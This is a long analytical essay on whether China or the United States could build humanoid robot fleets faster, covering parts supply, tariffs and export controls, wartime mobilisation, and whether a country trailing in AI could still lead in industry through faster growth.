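China comes much closer to supplying its own machine tools. VDW's figures for output, exports and domestic sales imply that it imported about €3.8 billion of them in 2025, or 15% of what it used. That share probably understates its dependence, because factories will import only the kinds they can't buy at home. The government's new five-year plan classes machine tools as a critical core technology, so China is likely to spend more on closing this gap.

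### What American companies have built

Tesla plans to make far more humanoids than any other American company. *Tesla ramps Optimus to hundreds a week, but the robots can't generalize* (Lambert, 2026) cites a report by The Information that Tesla built a few dozen Optimus robots a week in the second quarter of 2026 and several hundred a week in August. Managers were aiming for a line that could make more than 1,000 a week by the end of the year.

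If "several hundred" means 300 to 500 a week, Tesla would build 6,600 to 11,000 robots between August and December at that rate. AgiBot, the largest Chinese maker, shipped about 8,400 in the first half of 2026, or about 320 a week. Tesla may therefore already be building humanoids as fast as AgiBot was shipping them a few months earlier.

Tesla keeps most of these robots for testing, training and collecting data, so they probably don't appear in the shipment counts that give China 97% of the market. Tesla intends to sell a different version, which has to meet stricter durability standards. The company hasn't confirmed the weekly figures. EconoTimes' *Tesla Starts Optimus Production Without Giving an Output Target* (2026) reports that Tesla's October update to investors described the Fremont operation as an "Early Ramp".

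Tesla's planned capacity is much larger. The Fremont line is meant to reach a million robots a year, and *Tesla begins humanoid production in California* (Owens, 2026) reports that the first customers should receive robots for industrial work in 2027. A second factory, in Texas, has a long-term target of 10 million a year. *Tesla's Optimus Ramps Up* (Zhou, 2026) reports that construction there began at the end of March 2026 and that most of the main steel frame was up by September.

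Putting up the frame in six months is quick, but parts are a bigger obstacle than buildings. Even if each robot needed only six planetary reducers, as in Denain and Rivière's simple design, 10 million robots would need 60 million reducers, about 20 times the world's annual output. The Texas target is therefore a poor guide to how many robots Tesla will make in the next few years.

Other American makers are much smaller. Agility was making at most about 500 robots a year. Boston Dynamics belongs to the South Korean carmaker Hyundai, which has announced plans for an American factory that could make 30,000 robots a year. That would be a large increase for Boston Dynamics, but AgiBot and Unitree together shipped nearly half that number in six months.

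Refitting car plants could provide plenty of floor space. The United States makes roughly 10 million cars and light trucks a year, about a third of China's output. Epoch's figures imply that the factory space used to make ten cars could produce about nine humanoids. At that rate, converting every American car plant would provide enough space to make about 9 million humanoids a year, and converting a tenth of them would provide enough for 900,000. But Lambert reports that Tesla's suppliers were already struggling to maintain quality at a few hundred robots a week, and more floor space wouldn't solve that problem.

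### The price of avoiding Chinese parts

Bank of America estimated in 2025 that the components of Tesla's Optimus cost $50,000 to $60,000, compared with about $35,000 for a typical humanoid. The difference of $15,000 to $25,000 is a rough estimate of the cost of avoiding Chinese parts. It is probably too high, because Optimus's unusually complex hands would be expensive wherever Tesla bought the parts.

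A comparison of similar machines would be more useful. A SemiAnalysis estimate that CSIS cited in 2026 is closer to that. It suggests that the materials for a robotic arm could cost more than twice as much if they were all bought in the United States instead of China. An American maker could reduce the difference by buying some parts in Japan or South Korea.

The cost of parts matters a lot while robots have limited abilities and few buyers. Cheap parts let Chinese companies sell to universities, hobbyists and curious factory managers, and the income helps pay for larger production runs.

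A higher price would matter much less once robots could replace workers. A robot that did $30 worth of work an hour would earn back an extra $25,000 in about 830 hours, or five weeks of continuous running. At half a person's speed, it would take ten weeks. An American company could easily accept the extra cost, but it might wait years for a new supplier to install machines and learn to make reliable gears. Delay is therefore a more serious problem than price for a country trying to build a fleet quickly.

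### What American makers need from China

Magnets are probably the hardest Chinese parts to replace. China makes about 90% of the world's rare-earth magnets, which let a small motor produce a large force. In April 2025 it began requiring export licences for seven rare earths, including dysprosium, and for magnets containing them. Musk said that month that the rules had affected Optimus, and that China wanted assurances the magnets wouldn't be used for military purposes.

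China announced much broader rare-earth export rules in October 2025, then suspended them for a year as part of a truce with the United States. It kept the licensing system it had introduced in April, which lets the government slow a particular foreign industry, or even a particular company, without banning exports altogether.

Robots need a small enough quantity of magnets that new factories outside China could make a real difference. If each robot contained three kilograms of magnets, a million robots would need 3,000 tonnes. MP Materials, an American mining company with Pentagon backing, plans to be able to make 10,000 tonnes a year by about 2028. Carmakers and weapons makers will want much of that output, and the new factories will still need dysprosium.

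The American government has also tried to make mining outside China safer for investors. In January, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Negotiations to Adjust Imports* (2026) announced talks on critical minerals, including on minimum prices for processed minerals. A price floor would protect a new refinery if Chinese producers cut their prices, but it wouldn't make the refinery much quicker to build.

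American makers have more choice of suppliers for motors, sensors and reducers. MERICS cites a Chinese ranking of countries' overall competitiveness in such components, which gives Japan an A, China and Europe a B, and the United States a C. The ranking suggests that American companies could find good parts outside China. It doesn't show whether Japanese and European suppliers could make enough of them, and China's advantage is largely in volume and price.

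Robert Little, a former head of robotics strategy at the component maker Novanta, also thinks American industry most needs help with its lack of domestic sensors, actuators and precision gears. The Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒, which reported his comments, adds that the robot makers FANUC, Yaskawa and Teradyne Robotics have announced investments to expand production in the United States. These investments would help with assembly sooner than with parts. Tesla has shown interest in using Chinese suppliers for mass production, according to Zhou.

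### What Chinese makers need from abroad

China's dependence on foreign parts has fallen the most for reducers (the gearboxes in robot joints), as Chinese makers such as Leaderdrive have expanded. Japanese companies are still stronger at the high end, where gearboxes have to stay accurate through years of heavy use. A slightly less accurate gearbox is probably good enough for a humanoid that moves boxes.

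The gap in precision screws is wider. MERICS reports that Germany's Schaeffler and Japan's THK and NSK supply 90% of the ball screws used for precise positioning in robots. These screws turn a motor's rotation into straight-line motion. Designers can avoid some of them by using rotating joints with gearboxes, so losing access to the screws would force a redesign of some humanoids but wouldn't stop production of the rest.

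Foreign companies also lead in high-end industrial robots, and they still supply nearly half of the industrial robots installed in China. Some of them have factories in China, which could soften the effect of an embargo if the factories kept running and could replace imported parts.

Computing is China's most important remaining gap. Nvidia's Jetson modules combine a processor with the other electronics a robot needs to interpret camera images and control its movements. UBTECH, Unitree, AgiBot, Galbot and EngineAI were among the first to receive the latest version. Most leading Chinese companies use other Nvidia products, including software for training robots in simulation.

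The United States has restricted sales of its most powerful AI chips to China since 2022, although it has changed the limits several times. Those rules haven't focused on robot modules. MERICS explains that the modules' chips have relatively low memory bandwidth and can't connect to other chips, so they're poorly suited to training large models in data centres. It says the controls could widen as the modules become more powerful.

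Chinese companies could probably replace the modules in large numbers, though the replacements would perform worse. XPeng already uses a chip it designed in its Iron robot, and Huawei puts Chinese-made processors in tens of millions of phones a year. A robot's processor must handle more demanding computation than a phone's, and Chinese chip plants can't buy ASML's most advanced machines. But a fleet of 10 million robots would need about 10 million main processors, a modest number for an industry that already supplies phones. Getting enough powerful chips to train the robots' control models would be harder, and depends on China's wider position in AI.

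### Tariffs and export controls

The United States has declared robot imports a security threat but hasn't yet imposed a tariff specifically on robots. The Commerce Department opened an investigation into imports of robots, industrial machinery and parts in September 2025. Stan (2026) reports in *Robot imports ‘threaten to impair the national security’, Trump says* that President Trump signed a proclamation on October 28, 2026, that found a threat and ordered trade talks.

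Trump's officials have 180 days, until late April 2027, to report on the talks. If the talks fail, he could impose tariffs, quotas or fees, or set up a programme to encourage investment in American production. The proclamation says that American companies make too few of these machines to meet national security needs, and that components from "certain foreign entities" have cybersecurity weaknesses, but it doesn't name a country.

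Boston Dynamics' head of government relations, Brendan Schulman, called the decision a strong sign that the government will support a domestic supply chain. His company would benefit from that support, and the talks alone don't provide any money. The administration had also chosen talks over tariffs after investigating wind turbines and commercial aircraft, making this the third time in about three months.

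Other tariffs already raise the cost of industrial equipment. The White House's *Further Adjusting the Tariff Regimes for Imports of Aluminum, Steel, and Copper* describes a 15% duty on fixed industrial machinery and power equipment made largely of those metals. If this duty applied to imported machining centres, it would add about $29,000 to the average 2024 price of about $196,000. In November 2026 the administration proposed further tariffs on major trading partners over what it considers excess manufacturing capacity, according to AFP's *US Unveils Proposed Tariffs on Major Partners, Including EU and China* (2026).

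A tariff on Chinese robots would give American makers some protection from cheaper competitors, but a tariff on German grinding machines would make it more expensive for American gearbox makers to expand. Imposing both tariffs could slow the American build-up for years, unless foreign toolmakers responded by opening plants in the United States. Exempting equipment that American companies can't yet buy domestically would avoid much of the damage.

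AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that in October China proposed more controls of its own, on 23 AI technologies, including some involving models, agents and computing clusters. The draft covers deploying restricted models overseas, but not accessing them through websites or apps, and it exempts technology that is already public.

These rules would probably have little effect on sales of robot bodies. They could matter more for robots that run a restricted model on board, since exporting such a robot might count as deploying the model overseas. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk. Losing Chinese magnets would hurt an American manufacturer much more than losing Chinese control software, because American companies appear to lead in robot models.

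### If trade stays open

China would build most of the world's robots. Its companies could keep importing the screws and processors they lack, while using cheaper domestic parts for almost everything else. Denain and Rivière find it plausible that world output would reach 5 to 10 million humanoids a year three years after a surge in demand. If China made only two thirds of them, well below its current share, it would build 3.3 to 6.7 million a year. Tesla's Fremont line would build at most a million.

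The Chinese government would also help pay for the expansion. According to MERICS, one national and three regional funds have allocated 1 trillion yuan (about €120 billion) over 20 years to robotics and other emerging technologies. Some local governments cover up to 30% of the cost of automation projects. China's main weakness is that many of its humanoid companies are losing money in a price war. Some could go out of business just before demand rose sharply, although the survivors could buy their equipment and hire their engineers.

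With open trade, American companies could acquire a large fleet by importing finished Chinese robots or assembling their own from Chinese parts. How fast the fleet grew would then depend mostly on how much buyers would pay and whether the government trusted the machines. An imported fleet would do as much work as a domestic one, but its owners would rely on a rival country for spare joints and perhaps software updates.

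### If trade with China stopped

A complete break would hurt American production more at first. American factories would lose Chinese magnets, motors and many cheaper parts at once, and replacing even one part could take months of redesign and testing. Chinese factories would lose Nvidia's modules, but they could use stockpiles while they switched to domestic processors. Their robots might be less capable for a while, but production could continue.

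Much would depend on Japan, Germany and South Korea. If they traded with both sides, China would keep its supply of precision screws and high-end machine tools, and the United States would have to compete for the same equipment. China's lead would then be hard to reduce.

If the three countries cut off China as well, the two sides would be much more evenly matched. The American side would have a slightly larger share of the world's machine-tool production, most of the best precision components and much better chips. It would still be short of magnets and factory workers, and it would have much less experience making humanoids in volume.

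The supply of reducers, the gearboxes in robot joints, shows how long countries outside China might take to catch up. The world now makes enough reducers for about 500,000 simple humanoids a year. If factories outside China make half of those reducers, they could supply at most 250,000 humanoids a year, and only by diverting reducers from makers of industrial robots. Expanding production would require new machine tools and trained staff, which would take at least a year or two even with generous funding.

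China would therefore probably build a large fleet first in either version of a cut-off. The allied countries could approach China's output after several years if they started investing early and shared the work. They would take much longer if each country tried to build its own complete supply chain.

### In a wartime mobilisation

China's current lead in humanoid output would matter little in a long mobilisation. China may make about 50,000 humanoids in 2026, while Tesla's reported rate in August was equivalent to 16,000 to 26,000 a year. In Denain and Rivière's wartime comparison, output multiplies by 3.5 to 5.5 each year. If China and the United States both multiplied output by 4.5 each year, China would be only about five to nine months ahead.

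But China's industry could probably expand faster than America's. If Chinese output grew 5.5-fold each year and American output 3.5-fold, a 2.5-fold Chinese lead would become nearly tenfold after three years. China has four times the machine-tool production and eight times the factory workers of the United States, and its government is used to directing industrial investment. Its car industry is about three times as large, though neither country could quickly make enough gearboxes to supply all the car plants it converted to build robots.

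When American car companies turned to making tanks and aircraft in the Second World War, the United States was the leading industrial power, and its own steelworks and toolmakers could equip the new production lines. Today, the government could still order a car company to make robots, but nobody in the country makes the grinding machines needed in volume. The United States would have to build that industry first or get the machines from allies.

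A war could also cut the sea routes that both countries use. China imports about 82% of its iron ore, according to worldsteel's 2024 figures, while the United States is a net exporter. A blockade would badly damage Chinese steelmaking, but China's own ore would still be enough for about 170 million tonnes of iron a year. That is twice the entire steel output of the United States, and robots would need very little of it.

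American supply lines would be vulnerable in different places. Gearboxes from Japan and robots from South Korea would have to cross the Pacific, and factories in both countries are within range of Chinese missiles. German machine tools could travel a safer route, but Europe would probably want many of them for its own rearmament. The United States could reduce this risk by buying grinders and stockpiling magnets before a war, when a delay of a few months would do less harm.

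Both governments would also have more urgent uses for precision parts. Missiles, aircraft and ships need skilled machinists and accurate gears, and small drones need motors and magnets. Building humanoids that worked at half a person's speed would be a poor use of those resources while a country still had people available for factory work. Robots would become a higher priority if they could work reliably in munitions plants or replace workers who had joined the army.

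A short war would therefore probably end before either country had built a large fleet. In a longer war, China would have the advantage unless the United States kept its allies' factories working and connected to its own.

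## Could a country that trails in AI lead in industry?

A country a few months behind in AI could still lead in industry if it started with several times as much industry as the AI leader. China is roughly in that position today. Its chances would depend mainly on how fast automated industry grew, because the leader's few months' head start would matter more if output doubled quickly.

### What a head start is worth

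Suppose automated industry doubles its output every year, and two countries grow equally fast once they have the necessary AI. One gets the AI first, but the other has three times as much industry. Tripling takes 1.58 doublings (the base-2 logarithm of 3), so the smaller country would need a 19-month head start to catch up. With a two-year head start, as Binder points out, it would quadruple its output. Its industry would then be a third larger than its rival's when the rival got the AI.

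| Doubling time | Head start that makes up for a threefold gap | Growth during a 4-month lead | Growth during a 9-month lead | Growth during a 2-year lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 5 months | 2.5 times | 8 times | 256 times |
| 6 months | 10 months | 1.6 times | 2.8 times | 16 times |
| 1 year | 19 months | 1.3 times | 1.7 times | 4 times |
| 2 years | 38 months | 1.1 times | 1.3 times | 2 times |

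Most recent estimates put Chinese models four to nine months behind American ones. If output doubled every year, even a nine-month lag would leave China with more than half of a threefold lead. That lag would outweigh the lead only if output doubled in less than six months.

Growth would probably be slower than that at first. If output took four years to double and then two years to double again, as electricity generation does in Binder's model, a two-year head start would multiply a country's output by about 1.4 during the first doubling and by 2 during the second.

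The threefold figure for China's lead over the United States is rough. With yearly doubling, its lead in electricity use would equal 14 months of growth, and its lead in machine tools about two years. But the machine-tool lead would disappear if the United States could also use the output of Germany, Japan and Italy.

### How one country could outgrow the rest

The example assumes that countries of different sizes grow at the same rate. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson considers what would happen if larger economies grew faster. He asks whether growth alone, without any attack on other countries, could give a country a "decisive strategic advantage", the philosopher Nick Bostrom's term for a lead large enough to dominate the world.

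In recent history, economies have grown roughly exponentially, doubling about every 30 years. If they all grow at the same exponential rate, the ratios between them never change, and an American economy eight times the size of Britain's stays eight times as large. Once machines can do all the work, though, an economy can turn output into more labour, which produces more output. Davidson expects the growth rate itself to rise as a result, and illustrates this with the equation:

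Y(t) = Y₀ ÷ (1 − kY₀t)

Here *Y₀* is a country's starting output, *t* is time and *k* is a constant. The growth rate at any moment is *k* times current output, so a country with three times the output grows three times as fast. Suppose two countries start with outputs of 3 and 1. Under this equation, the larger country's output becomes infinite at a finite date. Halfway to that date, the outputs are 6 and 1.2, and the ratio has risen from 3 to 5. When 90% of the time has passed, they are 30 and 1.4, a ratio of 21.

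No real economy could follow this equation to the end, and it probably exaggerates the advantage of size. If the growth rate doubled after every three doublings of the robot population, which is in the middle of Forethought's range, a country with three times as many robots would grow about 1.4 times as fast. Even that estimate assumes each country learns only from its own factories. If a cheaper gearbox designed in Shenzhen soon reached factories in Texas, both countries would grow faster and the ratio of their robot populations would change much less.

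Trade complicates this further because countries that trade freely grow as one economy. The United States has about a quarter of world output, so the rest of the world could form a bloc and outgrow it. To outgrow everyone else, a country or bloc must start with more than half of world output, which the United States and its allies already have. Davidson thinks the country that leads in AI could pass half on its own. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and he estimates that a similar rise would give the United States about 70%. He thinks China could also pass half if it led in AI, especially if developing superintelligence took a massive industrial build-out.

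Those are shares of GDP, which includes services such as haircuts and legal advice as well as machines. China is much closer to Davidson's threshold in steel and machine tools, which are used to build factories, than it is in GDP.

No country makes everything it needs, so cutting off trade would reduce its output. Davidson answers that a country with more than half of world output could accept a temporary loss. If ending trade cut every country's output to a third, for example, each country's share of world output would stay the same. But the losses probably wouldn't be equal. A country that lost access to ASML's chipmaking machines would suffer much more than one that lost a supplier of washing machines.

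Davidson takes the spread of technology most seriously, because copying is easier than inventing. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting existing technology. More recently, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model using training techniques from American companies. Davidson thinks OpenAI made its o1 model much easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance rose with computing power.

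American companies would also have good reasons to spread their technology. Most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so they could earn a great deal by directing production in, say, Germany. The new robots would then be in Germany too. Davidson concludes that a country could probably outgrow the rest of the world only through a large, well-coordinated effort to stop technology spreading, and he doesn't know whether any country would make that effort.

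Members of a winning bloc also risk being left behind themselves. If 51 of 100 equal partners could leave the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could later do the same to the remaining 25. Davidson thinks a shared ideology might hold a bloc together, and a single country wouldn't have this problem because its government could stop part of the economy from breaking away.

### Would a six-month lead be enough?

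An *AI 2027* co-author argued in the comments on Davidson's essay that a six-month lead could be decisive even for a country as small as Israel, as long as nobody attacked or blockaded it. If AI made the leader's research 100 times faster, engineers elsewhere would still need months to take apart a new product and learn to make it, and by then it would be obsolete. Leaks would also stop once AI systems replaced the employees who knew the secrets.

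Davidson replied that the trailing countries would also have AI, and that a country copying a technology has more clues to work from than one inventing it. But he accepted that a six-month lead could be enormous while AI was rapidly improving itself. He compared such a lead to having a thousand times as many researchers, each thinking four times as fast. He expected the gap to close once the software stopped improving so quickly, which would let the other countries catch up if industry still had years of growth ahead. The commenter thought the leader would own more than half of the world's useful industry by then.

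A country would have to grow extremely fast to match the rest of the world's industry in six months. Even if the others stood still, a country with a quarter of the world's industry would have to triple it, which means doubling every 3.8 months. A country with 1% would have to double every four weeks. Davidson thought it was hard to know whether even doubling times of under three months would be possible so soon.

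His essay includes a similar calculation for a single company. A company that started with $1 trillion of equipment and buildings would have to double them every month for nine months to overtake the roughly $400 trillion owned by everyone else. He would bet against this happening immediately after AGI, but he later decided it was more plausible for AI that had already improved itself a great deal.

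Companies that control scarce equipment could also bargain. Davidson pointed out that ASML could turn down a poor offer, wait six months and work with whoever came second. The commenter thought a superintelligent AI could buy parts from ASML's suppliers and build the machines itself. Davidson replied that this would take many months, because ASML had built up its factories from years of its suppliers' output. China's magnet makers would have similar bargaining power, though their products are much easier to replace than ASML's.

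A six-month lead in AI could be decisive, but only if AI first became vastly superhuman and then found a way to double industry within a few months. If industry doubled every year, the lead would give a country about 1.4 times the industry it would otherwise have.

### Would an authoritarian state build faster?

In Forethought's January 2026 podcast conversation *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and his colleague Will MacAskill discussed whether authoritarian states have a structural advantage in an industrial explosion, and whether such a state could lose the race to AGI but win the race to industrial dominance. Davidson's earlier essay suggests one way this could happen. Keeping technology at home means blocking profitable sales, which an authoritarian government could order but businesses and voters in a democracy would resist.

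*Regimes and industrialization*, a statistical study covering 200 years and most of the world's countries, finds that industrialisation is one of the few areas where autocracies may do significantly better than democracies. It argues that autocrats depend on different supporters, face different threats and have different policy tools, all of which push them towards heavy industry. The Loop's *Playing the long game* defends democracy's economic record, but accepts as partly true the related argument that short-sighted voters keep elected leaders from investing as quickly as autocrats do.

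An authoritarian government might also be able to hold down consumption. On Binder's figures, a country that reinvested nearly all its output would, in about four years, triple its lead over one that reinvested half. China's weak consumption, which economists usually see as a problem, could become an advantage if the country had something useful to invest in.

The size of an economy is a poor measure of its technology. Davidson and MacAskill also discussed whether having twice a rival's GDP could amount to a 30-year lead in technology, enough for military dominance. Economies have taken roughly 30 years to double. By the same reasoning, China's steelmakers would be more than a century ahead of America's, because China produces twelve times as much steel.

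The case against an authoritarian advantage is that authoritarian governments invest a lot but often badly. Asialink's *Why China can’t win the AI-led industrial revolution* accepts that China can mobilise massive resources and produce successes like DeepSeek, but argues that an industrial revolution needs a long series of innovations in technology, business and institutions, each building on the last. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik but fell behind in the next industrial revolution. The article also argues that weak demand, overcapacity, falling prices and heavy government debt will hold China back.

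Waste could cancel the advantage of investing more. If growth is proportional to useful investment, a country that wastes 40% of what it invests will double its output every 20 months instead of every 12. It would then grow no faster than a country that reinvested half its output without waste.

China's humanoid industry shows some signs of this waste, including a price war and sales to government-sponsored research centres. But spare capacity, such as Leaderdrive's capacity to make more reducers, would be valuable in a sudden boom.

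The Soviet comparison is also less convincing than it once was. According to Chatham House's *China’s ‘smart authoritarianism’ has upended ideas about autocracies’ limitations* (2025), many observers in the 1990s expected China to stall at middle incomes because they thought authoritarian governments couldn't foster innovation. China has since become a serious technological competitor. If AI did much of the inventing, being weak at innovation would matter less than it did for the Soviet Union.

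AI might also help with planning, but only up to a point. A reader commenting on the Forethought conversation noted that an AI could probably work out what a chair costs to make but would have more trouble finding out how much people want one. Prices now provide both kinds of information. Planning would be easier in the early years, when factories would mainly supply other factories and need known amounts of steel, power and machinery.

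It therefore seems plausible that authoritarian countries would have an advantage in the early years of automation, but not one large enough to assume that China would beat a democracy with similar industry. China's existing factories are a much stronger reason to expect it to do well.

### How far behind are Chinese models?

The clearest measurements of the lag in AI cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) finds that Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind the best proprietary models on December 3, and that Amazon's open model, Ergo, was 177 days behind. Epoch AI estimates that the best open models have lagged by an average of four months since January. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) estimates a lag of 4.4 months, based on the length of tasks models can complete.

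The true gap may be larger. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, finds a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't train on private questions, so those results are probably a better guide to general ability. The comparisons also leave out any stronger models that companies keep for internal use. Ahmed (2026) warns in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind because of export controls, immature chip technology and a crackdown on distillation.

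Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. American companies strengthened their defences against it in 2026, and Chinese companies then released no major flagship for about two months. *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？* (佘, 2026) reports that some people took this as proof that Chinese progress had depended on copying. In October, Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, which *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership* (Franzen, 2026) reports scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. Moonshot can evidently still make progress, though the new defences may not have stopped all copying.

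The gap between Chinese and American AI models changes with each major release. Bloomberg Intelligence found that Chinese models performed 6% worse in June, after averaging 10–15% worse over the previous year, according to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026). A lag of four to nine months is a reasonable summary for late 2026, but it mostly describes coding and other office work.

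### Would Chinese AI be good enough to run robots?

A robot that lays bricks needs a model that is good enough at laying bricks, not the best model in the world. If Chinese AI reached that level nine months after American AI, Chinese robots could start nine months later. The American lead might widen after that, which would help American companies design better factories, but the Chinese robots would still lay bricks just as well.

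American Affairs argues that China became a peer of the United States by selling good enough products at very low prices, and that it could do the same in AI. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that companies will use more open models for repetitive automation, and that closed models could pull ahead where developers train them directly on users' feedback. That kind of training might favour China in factory work, because its companies operate far more robots.

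Robot control could still be a weaker point for China than language models. Mozilla finds that open and closed models can both do software tasks that take a person less than eight hours, but there is no common test for making a similar comparison in robotics. The American lead in robot control could therefore be longer or shorter than nine months.

Distilling a language model would probably help with planning a robot's work but much less with movement, since text contains little information about how firmly to hold a piece of cloth. Chinese companies might learn more by studying American robots than from distillation. A robot has to make its fastest decisions on board, so a company that exports robots also exports the models that control them. Encryption could make those models hard to copy, but Davidson considers it unrealistic, in his Forethought essay, to stop another country from obtaining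 robots and taking them apart.

### Would limited computing hold back the fleet?

A large fleet would need many AI chips in data centres as well as processors inside the robots. Ten million robots working 6,000 hours a year at half a person's speed would do the work of 15 million people. Controlling them would take roughly 920,000 chips on Binder's central estimate, or 2.8 million if Chinese chips were a third as fast.

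That seems manageable for a country able to build 10 million capable robots, and robots that did more of the computing on board would need fewer chips. But the estimate is very uncertain. If each worker required a thousand times as much computing, the fleet would need hundreds of millions of chips, and China's limited ability to make advanced chips would hold it back severely.

Even on the central estimate, the robots would compete with AI research for chips. 佘 notes that Chinese companies already have less computing power and money than their American rivals. A million chips used to run factories wouldn't be available to train the next model, so building robots quickly could make it harder for China to catch up in AI. If the fleet doubled every year, its chip supply would have to grow as fast, without ASML's most advanced machines.

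### Could the AI leader design around its weak industry?

Better AI could make industry grow faster as well as start sooner. If American industry doubled every eight months and China's every 12, the United States would close a threefold gap in just over three years. If American industry doubled every six months, closing the gap would take 19 months. Both rates are within Binder's range for an economy redesigned around cheap robot labour.

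However, the United States would have to stay ahead for the whole 19 months. If China were nine months behind, it could begin redesigning its own factories well before that period ended. The American strategy would work much better if the lead in AI grew to several years, or if China couldn't get enough chips to use its own AI.

Clever design could also reduce the number of scarce parts in each robot, but the United States would still need to build or import machine tools and power stations.

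Using other countries' factories would be quicker, because American AI could direct the people already working in German, Japanese and South Korean plants. But Davidson notes in his Forethought essay that competition between AI companies might leave most of the profit with foreign manufacturers. The United States would then have access to a lot of industry without controlling it. That access could be enough to match China as long as the alliance held.

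China's large workforce would matter less once robots could do nearly everything. Binder argues that a small country with automated industry could have far more firepower than a much more populous country without it. But a country benefits from AI only if it uses it, and he expects China to gain a vastly larger industrial base if the United States rejects automation and China doesn't. Delay could have a similar effect. If the United States led by nine months but then spent two years arguing over permits, it would start 15 months after China. With yearly doubling, China's threefold lead would have grown to sevenfold by then.
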